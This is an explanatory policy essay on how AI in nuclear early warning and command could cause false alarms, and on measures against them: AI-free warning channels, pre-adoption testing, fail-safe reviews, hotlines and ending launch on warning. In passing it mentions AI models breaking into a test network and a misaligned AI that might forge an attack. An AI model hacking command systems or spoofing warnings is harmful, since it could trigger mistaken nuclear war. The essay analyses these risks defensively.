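One benefit supporters claim is that promises create expectations, so a government that breaks one has to explain itself. RSIS sees a sign of this in the UN vote, suggesting that the nuclear powers opposed even a non-binding resolution to prevent such expectations from forming. That is possible, but the states gave other reasons, and three of them repeated their promise while voting no. The American promise is better evidence, because a new administration renewed it despite distrusting international rules on AI.

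The second benefit is that shared wording gives governments something to discuss. RSIS values the resolution mainly as a "platform" for working out what human control and oversight should mean in practice. Little has come of this so far. More than a year and a half after the Biden–Xi statement, the Arms Control Association found no active talks on putting the principle into practice.

AI Frontiers is probably right that a promise to leave launch decisions to humans changes little today, because no government is publicly known to want a machine to make them. It prefers limits on hypersonic weapons, which could leave leaders less time to think. Its argument is least convincing on AI advice. It says leaders would not blindly follow an AI against their own judgement, but an AI could shape that judgement through a summary or confidence score that nobody had checked.

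### Why is compliance so hard to check?

Nuclear arms control has mostly dealt with objects that inspectors can count. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, also provided for inspections of bases, but it expired in 2026. Nobody can count software this way. A country could switch overnight from a program that waits for human approval to one that does not, and the computer running it would look the same from outside.

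An inspector who could read the code would learn more, but the country would be showing a rival how it recognises an attack, and that knowledge could help someone fake one. The inspector would also need proof that the code shown was the code in use, and that nobody would change it after the visit. RSIS notes that states design these systems to be isolated and opaque, and are reluctant to reveal details about them.

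Even full access to the software would not show whether people were really in control. Suppose an officer has approved a program's last 1,000 assessments. The record of approvals would look the same whether the program was right every time or the officer stopped checking months ago. A government could find out by slipping deliberate errors into an exercise and counting how many its officers caught, but it would have little reason to show a rival a poor result.

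Outsiders sometimes learn how a secret system works. Much of what they know about Perimeter's crew comes from a former Soviet officer's recollections, not from an inspection. Democracies also reveal more than they have to. The Pentagon publishes some of its requests for new warning software, and members of Congress can question commanders in closed hearings. An American promise is therefore easier to check than a Chinese or Russian one. American officials could be wary of a binding agreement for this reason, because they might keep to it without being able to tell whether the other side did.

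Countries have signed arms control treaties without inspections before, with mixed results. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then secretly built up a vast germ weapons programme. Governments would probably be less tempted to cheat on a ban on automated launch, because a machine that retaliates automatically cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, so keeping it secret would lose much of the benefit. The promises that would matter most for false alarms are those limiting AI in warning centres, and governments have more reason to break these because AI can save time and staff there even if nobody else knows about it.

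### Warning and advice

Suppose software wrongly identifies a missile attack, a chatbot's summary of the intelligence seems to confirm it, and a president orders a launch. The launch would still comply with a promise of human control, because the president made the decision and crews carried it out. The table shows how the main texts apply to each step.

| Step | 2022 statement | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Section 1638's clause on human action | UN resolution, 2025 |
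|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software assesses a satellite track | Covered, if the step is "critical" | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A chatbot summarises intelligence about the crisis | Covered, if the step is "critical" | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear, if the chatbot is outside the nuclear system |
| The president decides | Assumed | Covered | Assumed | Covered |
| Crews carry out the order | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered |

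The first two rows are the important ones for a false alarm, and only the 2022 statement and the UN resolution reach them. The three governments that made the 2022 statement voted against the resolution, and none has said publicly what it would count as breaking its own promise. Three different arrangements could all claim to include human control of a missile warning:

- Engineers set the program's alarm threshold, and it then sends alerts by itself.
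- An officer sees the program's conclusion and approves it before it goes any further.
- An officer examines the satellite and radar data separately before seeing the program's conclusion.

The last arrangement gives much better protection than the others against both a faulty program and a forged track in the software that combines the data. It is also the slowest and needs the most staff. A government under pressure to respond quickly could move from this arrangement to the first without formally abandoning its promise.

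In the United States, a promise of human control coexists with widespread use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. He was referring to the analysis of large streams of data. Two months later, the administration renewed its promise to keep a human in the loop. The two statements are compatible because a person can still read and approve what the software has produced.

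One alternative is to restrict the software itself. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) proposes that the five NPT nuclear powers quickly agree to a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models, such as large language models, into nuclear command systems. The paper draws on confidential discussions among experts from those states. A scoring system would identify which models were too opaque or unreliable. Unlike a promise about launching, the moratorium would cover a chatbot that only gave advice.

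A moratorium would be as hard to verify as the existing promises, and it would ask governments to give up something they want. Saltini found that all five governments valued AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All five also endorsed keeping humans in the loop, but she could not tell how far they meant the same thing by it.

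## What else would reduce the danger?

A promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not prevent that person from being shown a false warning. Other proposals would improve the evidence behind a warning or give officers and leaders more time to examine it. The table shows how much each would help against accidental false alarms and deliberate fakes.

| Measure | Accident | Spoof |
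|---|---|---|
| A warning channel with its own software and no AI | Yes | Yes, unless the forger deceives the sensors or gets into both channels |
| Each sensor's report beside the combined assessment | Yes | Yes, if the fake is only in the combining software |
| Testing AI before adopting it | Yes, for errors the testers think of | Partly, if testers also play the attacker |
| Independent fail-safe reviews | Yes | Yes, if reviewers look for intruders as well as faults |
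| Pledges not to interfere with nuclear command | A little | Only against governments that keep their word |
| Crisis lines | Yes, mainly for explaining real launches | A little |
| Launch notices | Yes, for tests and space launches | No |
| Giving up launch on warning | Yes | Yes |

### A channel with its own software

In November 1979, direct feeds from the sensors exposed the false attack because they bypassed NORAD's computers. A modern equivalent would be at least one path from the satellites and radars to the command centres that runs on separate software and contains no AI. If the main system reported an attack and the separate path showed nothing, officers would know that one of them was wrong.

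The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop in Washington, comes close to the idea of a warning channel without AI. It recommends confining AI to certain parts of the nuclear command system, keeping it out of the most sensitive ones and separating human controls from machine inputs. But its main example of a forbidden area is launch authority, and participants counted early warning, where older rule-based AI already combines data, among the less risky uses. A warning channel without AI would therefore go further than the workshop did. It may be easier to build now than later, because much of the American system is still too old to run modern AI and its replacement is at an early stage.

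The drawback is having a second system to maintain, protect and staff. The two channels will also sometimes disagree during a real attack, and officers might then doubt a true warning.

Separately written programs are also less independent than they seem. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The programs failed on the same test cases far more often than chance would explain, because some cases were hard and different people made mistakes on them.

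The same problem affects a proposal in the interview study by Shaw and colleagues to have several distinct AI models vote on a warning. Suppose each of three models wrongly reports an attack in 1% of difficult cases, and the system raises an alarm only if at least two agree. If their errors were independent, the vote would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If half of each model's errors came from a gap in training data that all three shared, it would be wrong about 0.5% of the time. Voting would then halve the error rate instead of reducing it about thirtyfold. A channel that used fixed rules would probably share fewer errors with the models than another model would.

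### Showing the evidence behind a score

A cheaper measure is to show operators each sensor's report beside the combined assessment. In the earlier example of one ambiguous track, the screen showed 90% whether the radar had confirmed the missile or was out of action. A line reading "radar: no data" would have distinguished the two cases.

The main objection is that people may look at the evidence and still follow the machine. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists could see the scans throughout. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to about 45%.

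Warning officers would have less time than the radiologists, and raw sensor data may be harder to read than a scan. Requiring officers to record their own judgement of each sensor's data before they see the AI's score would probably help more. This would take perhaps half a minute of the three minutes that warning teams have on Blair's timetable. It would not help against a forger who altered the data before it reached the display, so the separate channel matters too.

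### Testing before adoption

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop found no agreed American guidance or measurements for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command. In a separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for a standard assessment that AI would go through before entering the system. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency that maintains American warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write it together. The assessment could have three parts:

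- Testers measure how often the model invents false information, using realistic data that may have to be secret.
- Real operators use the software in conditions close to actual service, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- Specialists attack the software, to see how both it and its operators respond.

The Pentagon's chief AI office would run the assessments with Strategic Command. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials that approves requirements for American nuclear forces. The council currently has nobody whose main job is AI.

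The second test is the most useful for false alarms. A program that is right 99% of the time may make a warning centre less safe if its officers stop checking its results, and testing the program alone would not reveal that. Only the third part deals directly with spoofing.

More money won't remove every limit on testing. By the same rule of thumb as for missed missiles, software would have to run for about 30 years without reporting a false attack to show that it would produce less than one a decade. Engineers can replay old data much faster than that, but the archives contain few events as strange as the moonrise of 1960. They can add simulated attacks, though one expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed urged great care with such synthetic data. The study suggests that countries could negotiate standards for synthetic data, since they could discuss how they test a warning system without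 revealing how it recognises a missile.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the American Joint Staff, doubts that AI adds much danger. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Long accepts that AI could cause a false alarm but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the present system as safe. However, Long gives no figures, and an assessment would compare the two systems.

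Experts also disagree about which uses are dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rated AI decision support as relatively low-risk and probably stabilising. Participants in the Federation's 2026 roundtable thought it could pose extreme risks. The two assessments may concern different software, since "decision support" covers both a searchable version of the president's briefing book and a chatbot that recommends a nuclear strike.

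An unchanged tool can also become more dangerous if staff use it for something new. They might adopt a program to summarise maintenance reports, then use it for intelligence, then for warnings. The 2026 report proposes requiring a new review, new tests and new authorisation for each new use. The Arms Control Association published a similar call for leaders to examine conventional sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks as well as the nuclear system itself. Such a review would cover the chatbot behind the Chinese ship incident, which a review limited to nuclear command would have missed. It would also be enormous, because nearly any military computer might supply information used in a nuclear decision.

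The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a more precise list of measures. The three organisations consider existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They plan to draw up a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there. Consulting those specialists is useful because most of the detailed proposals are written for American institutions. The project description does not yet list any measures.

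### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines a country's whole nuclear system for ways a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, says such reviews should be independent and periodic.

In December 2021 Congress ordered a review of all American nuclear systems. It ended in 2024 and was the first in more than 30 years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing*. The findings are classified, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it. The previous review, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, ended in 1992 and reportedly persuaded the Navy to use coded locks to control submarine missile launches.

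AI is a reason to repeat the exercise sooner. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the September article, argues that earlier reviewers could assume systems would behave largely as their designers intended, people's judgement would remain central and engineers could test the technology adequately. None of these is certain with AI. The American review also finished two years before models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, so its conclusions about hackers may already be out of date.

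A great political advantage of reviews is that they need no negotiation, because each country can examine its own weapons, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out. Berghofer (2025) lists four organisations that have promoted reviews since March 2020. In February 2023, one of them, a group of senior figures from Europe and North America, called on every nuclear-armed state to hold a review. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* records workshops in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain that discussed holding reviews but did not carry them out.

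A classified review can find real flaws, but its secrecy prevents it from reassuring a rival. A government could also hold a superficial review and announce that all was well. Shaw and colleagues want Congress to add a commission on nuclear security and AI, which would use the classified findings but produce its own recommendations. There is precedent for a commission having an effect, since the American promise to keep a human in the loop followed a recommendation from an earlier commission on AI.

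### Pledges not to interfere

Governments could promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested in 2014 that the United States, Russia and China should agree on this, and Acton has made related proposals. As of October 2024 no such agreement existed, according to Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

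A pledge would do the most to prevent the mistakes described earlier, in which a victim finds spies in its warning network and fears an attack. It could also prevent some accidents, because even software meant only to collect information might crash the computer it runs on. It would do little to stop a terrorist group, a third state or a misaligned AI that wanted to fake an attack.

A pledge not to hack nuclear command systems would require governments to give up something they value, since an intruder in an enemy's system might learn that an attack was coming or stop a launch order from getting through. Violations would also be hard to prove. China and the United States agreed in 2015 not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. A nuclear pledge could even make a discovered intruder more frightening, because the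 victim might conclude that the other side had broken its word to prepare for war.

The United States and Russia already have a more modest arrangement. Under a 1971 agreement, each must tell the other at once if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or shows signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The clause on interference fits a forged missile track well, though it was not written with AI in mind. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States.

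### Crisis lines and launch notices

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to pass between them during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text, not speech, which now also prevents anyone from using it to imitate a leader's voice.

CATALINK, a network proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, would extend this idea to all nuclear-armed states. Williams and colleagues describe such a network as encrypted, built to survive physical damage and cyberattacks, and able to connect two or more leaders. Shaw and colleagues want governments to give crisis channels the same priority and investment as nuclear weapons.

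A call between leaders would probably achieve little during a false alarm. If American screens showed a Russian attack and the president asked Russia's leader about it, the leader would deny it whether or not it was real, so the denial should barely change the odds that it was. The president would also have only about seven minutes to make the call. A direct line between leaders is more useful when something real needs explaining, such as a missile that has gone off course, or bombers starting their engines because of an alarm that their own side has just recognised as false. It could also help two countries targeted by a third party's forgery compare evidence in the days before any alarm, while there is time.

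Leaders also have to be willing to communicate. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. Some participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues also feared that a government might use a communications network to spread confusion.

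Launch notices address one cause of false alarms, a real rocket whose purpose is unclear. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least a day's notice of long-range missile tests. They have continued to give notice even when relations were very bad. The Kremlin said an automatic message warned Washington half an hour before Russia fired a new type of missile at Ukraine in November 2024. But a notice can fail to reach the people who need it. Russia had received one for the Norwegian rocket of 1995, but it never reached the radar crews. Notices also don't help against a fake attack, because a real attack would come without one too.

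Sharing the warning data itself could do more. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange information on missile launches, but disputes over tax and liability held it up and it never opened. Had the centre opened, a forger who put a false Chinese attack on American screens would also have had to deceive the Russian system. If the apparent attacker were Russia, however, American officers would have little reason to trust Russian data showing no missiles.

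### Giving up launch on warning

Every measure so far is meant to make warnings more reliable or easier to question. Giving up launch on warning would make a false warning much less dangerous, because leaders would wait for nuclear explosions, which nobody can forge, before retaliating. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 report notes that changes in doctrine can also give leaders more time to decide, possibly at less risk than AI. This change would give them hours or longer instead of a few minutes.

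Blair argued for ending launch on warning, as does the Union of Concerned Scientists. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and later defence secretary, went further and wanted to scrap the silo-based missiles. Short of that, a president could order the military to stop planning and practising for a launch on warning, or engineers could make a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles.

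One way to judge the policy is to ask how sure a president would need to be before launching. If the aim is to keep the expected harm as low as possible, launching makes sense only when:

**odds that the attack is real > harm of launching on a false alarm ÷ harm of waiting through a real attack**

Suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake would do 100 times as much harm as losing the chance to launch early. The president would then need to be about 99% sure that an attack was real before launching. The figure of 100 is invented, but a country with missile submarines could still retaliate if it waited. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, agreement between satellites and radars gave a 99.9% probability of a real attack if their errors were independent. If a spoof that fools both were even a tenth as likely as a real attack, the probability would fall to about 91%. So a president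 who took spoofing seriously could hardly ever be sure enough to launch, however good the sensors were.

Supporters of launch on warning have a strong reply. They argue that this calculation takes the chance of an attack as given, whereas the threat to launch early is meant to deter one. If giving up that threat made a real attack even slightly more likely, the harm could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a launch over a rare false alarm. Supporters therefore prefer to leave the enemy unsure whether the country would launch on warning.

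That increase would probably be small for the United States. The country has about 400 missiles in silos, and an attacker that aimed two warheads at each would use around 800, roughly half of the long-range warheads Russia had deployed when New START expired, and would still face the American submarines. The threat to the command system is the more serious objection, but better communications and a clear line of succession would reduce that threat. The case is harder to make for Russia, which keeps more of its force on land and may trust its submarines less, and for any country that believes AI is making its hidden missiles easier to find.

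Storing warheads separately could also lead to a race in a crisis, because each side might hurry to put its warheads back and would see the other doing the same. Keeping missiles always ready avoids that race. Changing only the plans would avoid it too, but no rival could check that they had changed. Shaw and colleagues describe a possible way to check physical measures using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A country could in principle prove that its forces had not gone to higher alert without showing where they were. Nobody has used this on a nuclear force, and the proof would be only as trustworthy as the electronic tags or sensors that supplied the data.

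Governments have taken weapons off alert without any of this. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older silo missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded by doing the same with about 500 Soviet missiles. But relations were unusually good then, and both countries kept their newer missiles ready to fire.

### How much would these measures lower the risk?

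The best available estimates come from the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. Most participants then estimated how six policies would change that chance, and how likely governments were to adopt them after a decision within about three years. The table shows the median answers for the four policies closest to warning and command, and for all six together.

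| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
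| All six policies | 50% | 42% | – | – |

These cuts are relative to each person's own starting estimate. For an expert who began at 5%, a crisis network would lower the risk to 3.75%. But the experts put the chance of such a network existing at only about 15%, so the expected cut is about 4%, from 5% to 4.8%.

The two groups seem to disagree partly about how often nuclear war would begin by mistake. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance that a country would use a nuclear weapon by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and a 1% chance of deliberate use. The superforecasters gave 0.1% for mistaken use and 0.5% for deliberate use. Fail-safe reviews would help less if mistakes are that rare, and some participants gave this as their reason for doubting them. Others replied that reviews could also improve how leaders make decisions in a deliberate war.

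Ending sole authority was the only one of the six policies that a noticeable share of participants (8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters) thought would increase the risk. They worried that it would slow the response to an attack and make American threats less credible. Critics of giving up launch on warning, which was not among the six policies, raise the same objections.

The percentages are informed opinion, not measurements. Few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and the survey took place before AI models could break into well-defended test networks. Participants who forecast a lower risk if every nuclear-armed state joined a network may also have been partly reflecting the better relations that would have led those states to join. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in a similar exercise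 and attributed it mainly to deep disagreement about how nuclear crises escalate. More careful forecasting would not settle that disagreement, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war.
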